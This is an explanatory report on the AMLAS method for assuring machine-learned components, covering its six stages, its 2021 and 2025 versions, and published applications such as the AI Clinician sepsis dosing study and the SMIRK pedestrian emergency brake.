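# Published applications of AMLAS to healthcare, automotive and aerospace systems

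## What AMLAS asks for, and who has published a use of it

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe enough to use in a larger system, such as a car, a satellite or a hospital's diagnostic service. It comes from the University of York, where Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out its six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The stages run alongside the component's development.

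The six stages produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. Machine learning makes them harder to write because the data set largely replaces the specification that engineers would write for ordinary software and check the code against. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples, so the argument has to cover the data and the training as well as the finished product.

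AMLAS supplies an argument pattern for each stage, which is a reusable outline of claims and evidence with blanks for the details of the system. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing an argument as a tree, with a claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. The team fills the blanks with artefacts (documents, data sets, models and results), each labelled with a letter, starting with [A] for the system safety requirements. Each stage ends when the team has filled in its pattern, and the completed patterns together make up the component's safety case.

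AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component and leaves the rest of the system to other standards. It starts from system safety requirements, which state what the whole system must do or avoid to control a hazard, and assumes they have been derived correctly. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into service.

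### The six stages, followed through a road-sign detector

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain AMLAS using an illustrative component that detects road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Nobody built the system, and its requirements, data faults and test curve are there to explain the method. The example therefore shows how AMLAS should work but doesn't provide evidence that it works.

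**Stage 1, scoping,** takes four artefacts as input: the system safety requirements and descriptions of the operating domain (the conditions in which the system will work), the system and the component. It produces a list of the safety requirements allocated to the component. These requirements do not yet mention machine learning and would apply equally to hand-written code. The stage supports the argument's top claim, that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.

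In the example, the hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and may enter a junction at speed. Safety engineers first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The detector judges single video frames, and each sign appears in many of them, so the engineers use the frame rate and the decision software's rule for combining frames to work out how many frames per sign the detector must get right. They then use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to calculate the distance at which detection must begin. The resulting requirement is that the detector shall find any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.

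Paterson and colleagues give no figure for the acceptable misses, the frame rate or the top speed, so a reader cannot check how they arrived at 95% and 80 metres. They also require the detector to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The probability of reporting a nonexistent stop sign must be below 1% in each frame, because a car that brakes for no reason risks a rear-end collision. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would still produce a false sign every three or four seconds on average, so the requirement only makes sense if the decision software filters out most of them.

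**Stage 2** turns the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements that engineers can test a model against. Its outputs are the ML safety requirements and the results of validating them, either through review by domain experts or by simulating a system that obeys them. Two claims depend on this stage: that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones, and that the model meets the ML safety requirements. Under AMLAS, at least one requirement must cover performance and at least one must cover robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

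The performance requirement for the road-sign detector is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines how many real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes overlap with the true ones. The robustness requirement is that the score must hold across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

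The step from metres to a score is the weakest in the example. Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that a box whose overlap is too poor for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that every box that breaks the limit also fails the score. Otherwise, a model could pass the test and still put signs in the wrong place. Using one number for three requirements also lets a model make up for missed signs with few false ones. Hawkins and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

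**Stage 3, data management.** The team writes data requirements based on the ML safety requirements, justifies them in a report, and collects three separate data sets. The developers train the model on the development data and run their own tests on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data until they consider the model fit for release. The team also keeps a log of how it gathered and altered the data, and documents validation results that show whether the data meet the requirements. The claim for this stage is that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model, and the argument pattern divides this claim by four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

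The example is most useful here because its imaginary data have realistic faults. The images must represent what the car's camera will see, but they come from a different camera, so the team argues that the two have comparable characteristics and the same resolution. The signs must be British, but the images come from Germany, so someone has to find and remove the foreign signs. Boxes must enclose the whole sign even where something obscures part of it, so the team trains its labellers and checks random samples. Every sign in the highway code should appear equally often, but wildlife warnings are scarce, so the team merges them into one class and discards some of the surplus speed-limit signs.

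Completeness requires images of each viable combination of conditions. The six features have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations for one type of sign, including impossible ones. The team has too few images in heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. In a similar case with 43 types of sign, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations. They concede that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness, so they ask the team to record the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

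**Stage 4, model learning,** takes the ML safety requirements, the development data and the internal test data, and produces a model, the internal test results and a development log that gives the reason for each choice of model type, parameters and training technique. The claim is that the model's development was sufficient, which covers the process as well as the scores. In the example, the developers choose YOLO, an established object detector, and start from a network that had already been used in a self-driving truck. Training has a random element, so they end up with many models, several of which meet the requirements. They plot missed signs against false detections and choose from the models that no other model beats on both counts. How to trade one kind of error against the other is a safety decision, and the log has to contain the reasoning.

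In **Stage 5, model verification**, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data. They may add formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has a specified property. They produce the results and a log that justifies the tests and records how the team kept the data from the developers. The claim at this stage is that the model satisfies each ML safety requirement on previously unseen inputs. Verification data need not be balanced and should favour difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

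The sensors on the imagined car cope badly with fog, so Paterson and colleagues would test for it separately using DeepCert, a tool that treats fog as a change to the image with an adjustable strength, ε. For a given ε, DeepCert can verify that no weaker fog causes the model to misclassify any image in the verification set. In an illustrative plot, precision falls as the fog thickens and drops below 0.90 at ε = 0.5. If 0.5 is more fog than the car should meet in normal operation, the team may argue that the model is robust enough.

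That argument has two gaps. The stated aim was a detector at least as capable in fog as a highly competent human driver, but no step of the test measures how well a driver performs. The argument also doesn't explain what 0.5 means in practice. It is a setting in a model of fog and would need translating into something like visibility in metres. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about formal verification in general, where a bound on ε is of little value until somebody expresses it in terms that matter in the operating domain.

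**Stage 6, model deployment.** Developers install the verified model on the real hardware and integrate it into the real system. This stage also takes in descriptions of the system and its environment, and it produces integration test results. The claim is that the component still satisfies the stage 1 requirements once it is in place. In the example, the developers worked with TensorFlow, a common software library for machine learning, but the car's computer needs the lighter TensorFlow Lite. The conversion stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may make the model worse. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's own hardware and checks the results against the three original requirements on missed signs, false signs and position.

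The stages form a loop. If the fog test fails, the team may go back to stage 3 for more foggy images, or to stage 2 to reconsider the requirements.

### What changed between 2021 and 2025

The 2021 guidance has 17 activities and 34 artefacts, lettered [A] to [HH]. The 2025 version has 18 activities and 36 artefacts, lettered [A] to [JJ]. The first 14 activities are the same in both, and the versions differ in stage 6.

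In 2021 that stage focused on how the system copes with the model's mistakes. It required the team to test the whole system against a set of operational scenarios, which are imagined sequences of events such as a lane change on a motorway. It also required an erroneous behaviour log, in which the team predicts the wrong outputs the model may give and the wrong inputs it may receive, so that the designers can prepare a response. In one example, the model stops detecting a pedestrian who passes behind another object for a few frames. The system can safely ignore such a short gap in detection because people do not disappear.

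Neither artefact is on the 2025 list. In their place, Paterson and colleagues ask for a deployment assumptions log, a specification of the deployment platform, a report validating that platform and an integration test plan. The log records what the developers assumed about hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the model will receive. They also add a claim to the pattern that assurance through the life of the system will deal acceptably with any assumption that fails in operation.

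Hawkins and colleagues already asked for checks on assumptions and outputs at run time, but the newer version gives monitoring more weight and divides it into two kinds. Online monitoring compares the component's performance in use with its safety requirements, and the system needs a fallback for when performance drops too low. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements out of date. The drawback of the revision is that it no longer has a separate document for predicted errors and the system's response to them.

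The labels [DD] to [HH] have changed meaning, so the same label may refer to different things in different safety cases. For example, [DD] was the erroneous behaviour log and is now the deployment assumptions log.

Judging by their dates and artefacts, the published applications appear to use the 2021 version of AMLAS, though one case is doubtful. The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, consists of 34 artefacts. The studies of a sepsis treatment recommender and a satellite wildfire alert appeared in 2022 and 2023, when the 2021 version was the only one. An extension to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take, dates from July 2025 but still lists operational scenarios and an erroneous behaviour log. It is unclear which version was used for an aid to prostate cancer diagnosis. Its safety case was published early enough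 for Paterson and colleagues to cite it, but two of its authors also worked on the 2025 version, and it deals with the problems after deployment that the new stage 6 addresses.

### The published applications

The University of York released AMLAS before anyone had validated it. Hawkins and colleagues called their text a first version and said case studies would follow in the coming months, so outsiders have to learn about AMLAS in practice mostly from its applications.

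This report counts a publication as an application of AMLAS only if it reports the results of carrying out AMLAS stages on a particular system. That rule excludes the guidance AMLAS has informed for defence, the English health service and the car industry. It also excludes the statement on York's web page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, that industries across the globe have used the method, because unpublished uses can't be examined. The same page lists three published examples: the sepsis recommender, SMIRK and the wildfire alert. Paterson and colleagues add the prostate cancer aid. They also connect stage 6 with Denney and Pai's work on monitoring uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks to help them taxi, but do not present it as an application.

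*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), mentions one forerunner, a 2020 study by Gauerhof and colleagues of pedestrian detection at crossings, which demonstrated parts of the framework. Four of AMLAS's six authors co-wrote that study, and some of its requirements reappear as examples in the 2021 guidance. The table omits it because it predates the six-stage guidance. The final row is the reinforcement learning extension by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

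| System | Domain | Year | Authors' relation to York | Stages covered | How far the system got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis | Healthcare | 2022 | Two of six authors are from York and co-wrote AMLAS | 1, 2 and 4, in the account of Paterson and colleagues | Tested on hospital records |
| SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake | Automotive | 2022 | None; Borg and colleagues worked at Swedish institutes and companies | All six | Run in a simulator |
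| Satellite wildfire alert | Aerospace | 2023 | Two of four authors are from York and co-wrote AMLAS | All six | Run as a simulated mission |
| Aid to prostate cancer diagnosis | Healthcare | 2025 | Two of seven authors are from York and co-wrote AMLAS | Chiefly 6, with a return to the hazard analysis behind 1 | Deployed, in clinical trials and clinical use |
| Wheeled delivery vehicle | Autonomous vehicles | 2025 | Imrie and colleagues all work at York; one co-wrote AMLAS | All six, adapted to reinforcement learning | Run in a simulator |

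Only the SMIRK study provides evidence of how well AMLAS works for people who did not write it. Borg and colleagues believed theirs was the first comprehensive use independent of the AMLAS authors, and Paterson and colleagues single it out as an independent source of evidence on the method's benefits and limits. The other four studies each had at least one AMLAS author available to explain unclear instructions. Involving an author is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it makes those studies weak evidence that a company could follow the guidance alone.

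The three applications that cover all six stages ran in simulation, and the safety case for the one deployed system is mainly about deployment. The AI Clinician and the delivery vehicle both used reinforcement learning, which is not the kind of learning AMLAS was mainly written for. Hawkins and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning systems might still benefit from the guidance, especially its stages on safety requirements and data.

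## A retrospective test on hospital records: the AI Clinician for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Blood pressure often drops so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Intensive care doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which refill the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. Too little treatment lets the organs fail, but excess fluid builds up in the body and causes damage, and too much vasopressor can lead to bleeding or a stroke. Doctors have no agreed way to find the best doses for a particular patient.

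The AI Clinician, which a team at Imperial College London published in 2018, recommends doses of both treatments. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the system. They tested it only on past hospital records.

### How the AI Clinician learned to dose

The model was trained by reinforcement learning on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. For each patient, the records give a sequence of states (such as blood pressure and laboratory results) and the doses clinicians chose in each state. The model chooses from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. In the original version, the only reward came at the end of the sequence, and it was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died.

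From these sequences the model estimates how much reward to expect from each dose in each state. For their later retraining, Festor and colleagues used a standard algorithm called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from giving dose a in state s, and moves that estimate step by step towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the doses available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. In this way the reward for survival works its way back from the end of the record to earlier decisions. The model then recommends the dose with the highest estimate.

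The AI Clinician could only study doses that clinicians had already given, whereas a chess program can try a move and see what happens. Its reward also did not depend on how a patient reached day 90, so nothing in the training directly discouraged a reckless dose. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski credit Yan Jia, who co-wrote AMLAS, with identifying the hazard that no hard-coded rule kept the model from making obviously dangerous decisions.

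### A forerunner: sudden changes of dose

Jia had already found such behaviour in a similar model. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted another team's reinforcement learning model, which was trained on the same database. They follow their own process and do not mention AMLAS, although Jia and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both the paper and AMLAS.

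Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers asked what would happen if somebody left out each step of the planned treatment process, did it late or did it wrongly. They found six hazards for vasopressors and examined one in detail, a sudden change between two consecutive doses, which can make blood pressure collapse or soar and can disturb the heart's rhythm. They listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation. Five lay in the model's design, training or data. The resulting requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice.

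Jia and colleagues then counted the patients in their test set who had at least one jump in vasopressor dose of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which in practice meant a jump between zero and the highest dose. Clinicians made such a jump for 60 of the 2,160 patients (3%), while the model would have made one for 756 (35%).

They revised the model in two main ways. They added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the model's inputs, because the present state alone doesn't show whether a new dose is a jump from the last one. They also added a term to the training objective that penalises any dose change above 0.75. After retraining, the number fell to 170 patients (8%).

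Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met. But 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the requirement didn't define "close to" numerically. The threshold also misses a large jump in dose. The model uses five vasopressor levels. The middle of the lowest non-zero level is 0.04 and the middle of the highest is 0.786. A jump between them is 0.746, almost as large as the one they penalised but just under the limit, so it is neither penalised nor counted.

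### Four hazards written as rules

Festor and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the AI Clinician. They call defining safety constraints for sepsis highly challenging, because experts have no consensus and there is no good simulator for exploring the limits safely. They therefore started from the extremes, because doctors can recognise some doses as dangerous even if nobody knows the ideal one.

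The clinicians on the team drew on their own judgement and the medical literature, and revised the list of scenarios several times. They looked for underdosing and overdosing of each of the two treatments, and could use only what the database recorded. The project page, the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, lists five scenarios, but the article lists four. Each scenario is a rule that pairs a patient state with a dose that is hazardous in that state.

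The rules use two pressures, both measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and is a rough indicator of how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's state | Hazardous dose | Data points in that state | Clinicians gave the hazardous dose |
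|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 (2.9%) | 15,630 times (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 times (2.5%) |
| Probable lack of fluid left untreated | Arterial pressure of 55 or less and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (under 0.1%) | 356 times (54%) |
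| Fluid overload made worse | Arterial pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The highest fluid dose, above 240 ml an hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 times (37%) |

The percentages in the fourth column are shares of 984,269 data points, not of patients. One patient contributes many data points, so the table doesn't show how many patients were ever in danger.

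The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous dose less often than the clinicians for three of the hazards. For the probable lack of fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. The article gives the model's rate for each hazard only in a graph. Blood pressure has no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds and found the same pattern.

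Their significance test divides the difference between the two rates by its expected random variation:

z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the average of the two rates and N is the number of data points in the relevant state. The size of N explains much of the result. With 661 data points, the rates have to differ by more than five percentage points to pass the usual 5% test. With 29,089, a difference of less than one point is enough. The same arithmetic puts a 95% margin of nearly four points either way on the clinicians' 54% for lack of fluid, against about 0.6 points for untreated low pressure, one point for fluid overload and 0.1 for excess vasopressor.

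These margins are probably too narrow. The formula is valid only if the decisions are independent, but many come from the same patient, whose condition and doctors change little from one data point to the next. The model and the clinicians also made their decisions about the same patients, so the comparison needs a paired test.

To investigate the clinicians' rates of 54%, Festor and colleagues trained a separate model for each hazard to predict when clinicians would give the hazardous dose, then measured which patient features influenced the predictions. The results suggest that some of the decisions that broke the rules were errors and others were deliberate judgements. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and low lactate, a substance that rises when organs lack blood, perhaps because they had decided to tolerate it in patients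 who were otherwise fairly well. Excess vasopressor was more common in the sickest patients, who may have needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. In fluid overload, clinicians tended to give the highest fluid dose when the patient was passing little urine, a common response that may do harm without helping the kidneys.

### Retraining with penalties

Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four rules, in addition to the final reward for survival or death. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the model's behaviour. The retrained model chose hazardous doses less often than the original for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth.

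| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all data points | Estimated value (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 (−1.5 to 0.6) |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 (99.5 to 99.5) |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 (89.2 to 90) |

The clinicians' total is exactly 1,000 lower than the sum of the counts for the four hazards. Festor and colleagues may have counted a decision once even if it broke two rules, or the total may contain an error.

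The team describes the retrained model as 12% less likely than clinicians to suggest a hazardous dose. About half of that difference existed before the retraining. The penalties removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or about 6%, leaving almost 19,000. The model will still choose a penalised dose wherever the expected gain in survival outweighs the 30-point penalty. This is a weak form of control for decisions that the team regards as obviously dangerous. A filter that blocked the four kinds of hazardous dose would have reduced the count to zero.

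The last column of the table, "Value", estimates performance as the average total reward that patients would earn if their doctors followed a given policy. The ranges come from resampling the data 2,000 times. The retrained model scores 90, compared with 99.5 for the original. Festor and colleagues conclude that the usual trade-off between safety and performance is not really apparent here.

The two scores are not directly comparable because they use different rewards. The retrained model loses points for each hazardous dose it still recommends, while the original model does not. The drop of 9.5 points could therefore come from the penalties, from lower expected survival, or from both. Scoring both models with the original reward would have separated these effects.

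The scores are also hard to believe as forecasts. If survival scores 100 and death scores -100, an average of 99.5 means that nearly every patient survives, and an average of 0 means that about half die. Better dosing alone could hardly achieve that. The estimates may still rank the policies correctly, but their narrow ranges show only that resampling the same data gives similar answers, which does not rule out a bias in the method.

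### The AMLAS stages in the study

The hazards belong to stage 1, the testable rules to stage 2 and the changes to the reward to stage 4. Festor and colleagues state that they did not address data management (stage 3) or field testing (stage 6). For data management, they refer to the 2018 publication.

Stage 5, as AMLAS defines it, is also missing. Festor and colleagues describe the 984,269 data points as the training data set, and they counted the retrained model's hazardous recommendations on those same records rather than on separate verification data. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, used a separate test set in 2021.

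The study's main contribution is its work on requirements, but that work has gaps. None of the four rules covers robustness, although AMLAS requires at least one that does. Because there was no simulator, only experts could validate the rules. The two clinicians who supplied that expertise, Anthony Gordon and Matthieu Komorowski, had also helped create the AI Clinician.

The team also did not set an acceptable rate of hazardous doses. They compared the model with clinicians, whose own rate was above 50% in two of the four states. Without an acceptable rate like the one the road-sign example started from, a safety case could claim that the model is better than past practice on these four measures, but not that it is safe enough.

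The article does not assemble its evidence into a completed AMLAS argument. Jia and colleagues went further in their 2021 study, although they did not use AMLAS. They drew a partial safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, starting from the claim that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors is under control. They developed the branch on sudden dose changes and marked the others as unfinished.

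### The limits of hospital records

A hospital record shows only the outcome of the dose the patient received. If the model recommends a different dose, the outcome of that dose is unknown. Off-policy evaluation, the technique behind the value scores, tries to estimate it, typically by giving more weight to patients whose clinicians chose the dose the model would have chosen. The estimate becomes unreliable when there are few such patients, or when clinicians had reasons for their choice that the database does not record.

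Festor and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they did not assess whether patients who received the hazardous doses fared worse. The doses are therefore called hazardous on the basis of expert opinion and earlier research, and the study provides no evidence from its own data that avoiding them saves lives.

The lack of recorded reasons for doctors' decisions also distorts the comparison between the model and clinicians. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but expects that the data still included some people at the end of life whose low blood pressure had deliberately been left untreated. Other patients needed unusual care, such as vasopressors to hold blood pressure abnormally high after certain brain haemorrhages. Each such case counts as a hazardous decision by the clinician, even though the clinician was right, and so makes the model look better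 by comparison. It also gives the model a misleading example to learn from.

Every state in the records follows from doses that clinicians gave, and a model in charge of dosing would lead its patients into different states. A larger or cleaner database would not remove this limitation. The retrained AI Clinician favours low doses of vasopressor more than the original did, so its patients might spend less time with very low blood pressure and more with high blood pressure. Its 1.9% rate of hazardous recommendations applies to states that followed clinicians' doses, and the rate could be higher or lower if the model controlled dosing.

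Good results on past records do not always carry over to patient care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in use. A good average can also hide poor results for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most want advice.

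### Would the rules be enough without the model?

If clinicians can write down which doses are dangerous, what does the model add? A hospital could program the four rules into its prescribing software and warn doctors whenever they broke one. The warning would be easy to explain, and testers could check it completely.

Festor and Komorowski reply that the rules identify a few bad doses without identifying a good one. They compare them with rules that stop a self-driving car from reversing into a wall, which make the car safer without teaching it to drive. The figures support this. At most 16% of the data points fell into any of the four states, so for the great majority no rule applied. Where one did apply, it left most of the choice open. The rule on high blood pressure, for instance, excludes only the highest vasopressor dose and leaves the doctor to choose among the others.

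This reply supports the model's usefulness but weakens the case for its safety. A simple filter would enforce the rules better than the penalties did. A hospital would need the model for decisions the rules do not cover, and the study's evidence is weakest for those decisions. It consists only of the model's estimated value, which is subject to all the problems of inferring outcomes from records.

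The four rules do not cover every known danger either. Festor and colleagues name others that a finished system should consider, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Their list does not include sudden changes of vasopressor dose, the hazard that Jia and colleagues found in 35% of patients under a similar model. Each rule applies to a single decision, so none can detect a jump in dose between two decisions. A model could satisfy all four and still go from no vasopressor to a very high dose and back, as long as the patient's blood pressure stayed within the limits.

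### The clinician as a barrier

Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim makes sense only for a component's role in a particular system. The AI Clinician only advises a doctor, who makes the decision, so much of the safety case depends on whether the doctor will notice bad advice.

Jia and colleagues drew this dependence as a bow-tie diagram. The unwanted event stands in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines that join them. In their first diagram the event is that the model recommends a sharp change of dose. That event then becomes one of the causes in a second diagram, where the central event is that the patient receives the dose. The clinician is one of the barriers in between. As a simple calculation,

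chance of a hazardous dose = chance that the model recommends it × chance that the clinician lets it through.

Festor and colleagues estimated the first factor from the records but had no estimate for the second. Jia and colleagues had none either. They list a doctor's excessive trust in the machine among the causes of harm but do not estimate how often it would occur.

In the 2025 simulation study, Festor and colleagues brought 38 intensive care physicians into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician saw six patients. For each patient, they prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme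 underdosing or overdosing.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval: 75% to 91%). They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, losing any benefit those recommendations offered.

The abstract's higher figure of 92% includes cases where the physician didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Counting these cases assumes that a senior doctor would be available and would reject the recommendation. The preprint, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), reported the rise from 83% to 92% as statistically significant (p = 0.027), but in the final paper it is not (p = 0.0823). The final p-value is about three times the first, which fits the correction for multiple comparisons that the final paper describes. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians,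 so a hospital that relied on this safeguard would need seniors on hand.

Advice that a physician rejects may still influence the prescription, and a count of stopped recommendations does not capture such partial shifts. Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of all trials after they saw the screen. Their vasopressor dose changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. Unsafe recommendations were further from what they had first prescribed, so the dose had more room to change.

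Explanations did not seem to help. The screen gave reasons for each recommendation, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked, though they worked for only half of them. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations and did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" also tried to persuade the physician to accept the advice, and two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the dangerous dose.

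The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, instead of taking them from the AI Clinician, so that every physician would face the same test. In 2022 Festor and Komorowski had described the simulation as the next AMLAS stage, in which they would deploy the tool. The published experiment provides evidence about doctors but none that the AI Clinician works once installed.

Several features of the experiment probably made bad advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. They also chose their own dose before seeing the system's. Jia and colleagues had proposed the same order for early trials, but expected hospitals to stop having doctors choose first once they trusted the model. The unsafe doses were meant to look wrong to most clinicians. A companion paper, *Eye tracking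 insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that other doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Festor and colleagues accept that using extreme doses may overstate how often doctors would intervene.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested less obvious errors by giving 228 critical care physicians in the United States imperfect AI advice on six complex sepsis decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56% of the time, compared with 32% if they had always followed it. Those who received less prescriptive advice did so 43% of the time. Doctors can thus correct much poor advice, but in this experiment they still often missed the optimal treatment.

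The barrier may also weaken as doctors get used to the system. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors include Jia and Habli, warns that the usual way of combining doctors and AI could reduce the doctor to a "sense check" on the machine. A doctor who no longer works out a dose independently has less to compare the recommendation with.

Multiplying the 1.9% of recommendations that were hazardous by the 17% of these that doctors let through gives about 0.3% of decisions, which may be too low because the AI Clinician's errors are often ones that doctors make too. In the records, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated 54% of the time. A doctor who was already going to leave it untreated has no reason to stop a model that recommends the same. For these patients the catch rate could be far below 83%, and a safety requirement based on the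 simulation would allow the model too many mistakes.

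## A complete safety case built in simulation: requirements and data for the SMIRK pedestrian brake

The team that built the SMIRK pedestrian brake had no data from real roads, but unlike the sepsis team, which relied on hospital records, it had a simulator. The team could simulate any scene it wanted, so it was able to work through all six AMLAS stages, but the finished safety case applies only to a simulated car on a simulated road.

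SMIRK came out of a two-year Swedish project in which the research institute RISE worked with four companies: Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech. It runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industry-grade driving simulator. Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) present it in *SMIRK* as a fully transparent system for other researchers to study, and the code, training data and safety case are all public. On its project page, *SMIRK*, RISE forbids any use of the system in a real vehicle.

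Borg and colleagues consider their work independent of the AMLAS authors, but they invited those authors to give an interactive workshop to make sure they applied the method properly. The study therefore doesn't quite show how a team would manage with the written guidance alone.

### From radar to brake

The driver still does the driving, and SMIRK's only action is to brake. It decides in five steps:

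1. A radar detects an object ahead. Software estimates the time to collision, which is roughly the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It assumes that neither the car nor the object will change speed or direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. This is a YOLOv5 model, from the same family as the road-sign detector in the AMLAS example. The team trained it from scratch on simulated images.
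3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
5. If every check passes, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers (1,024 here) and then tries to rebuild the image from them. After training on pedestrians, it should rebuild pedestrians well and anything else badly. The measure is the mean squared error,

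error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is one of the n values in the original image and x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value. SMIRK rejects the object if the error exceeds 0.004.

Borg and colleagues first fed the autoencoder the whole camera image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a ball changed too little of the image to be detected. They now cut out the detected object and stretch it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This works better on objects, but SMIRK has lost a possible way to detect that the car has left its operating domain. The autoencoder also ignores anything closer than 10 metres, where it proved unreliable. Once it has rejected an object, SMIRK continues to treat that object as an anomaly.

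SMIRK brakes only when the pedestrian detector, the anomaly detector and the rules all allow it, so each added check makes false braking rarer and missed pedestrians more likely.

### One requirement, traced downwards

The safety case rests on a single system safety requirement: SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. All the partners took part in a workshop to find out how that could go wrong, and they identified two hazards.

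The first hazard is a missed pedestrian. The team rated its severity as very high but also rated the driver's ability to control the situation as high, because the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. Its severity is also high, and the driver cannot counteract it. These ratings help explain why the design has so many checks against ghost braking.

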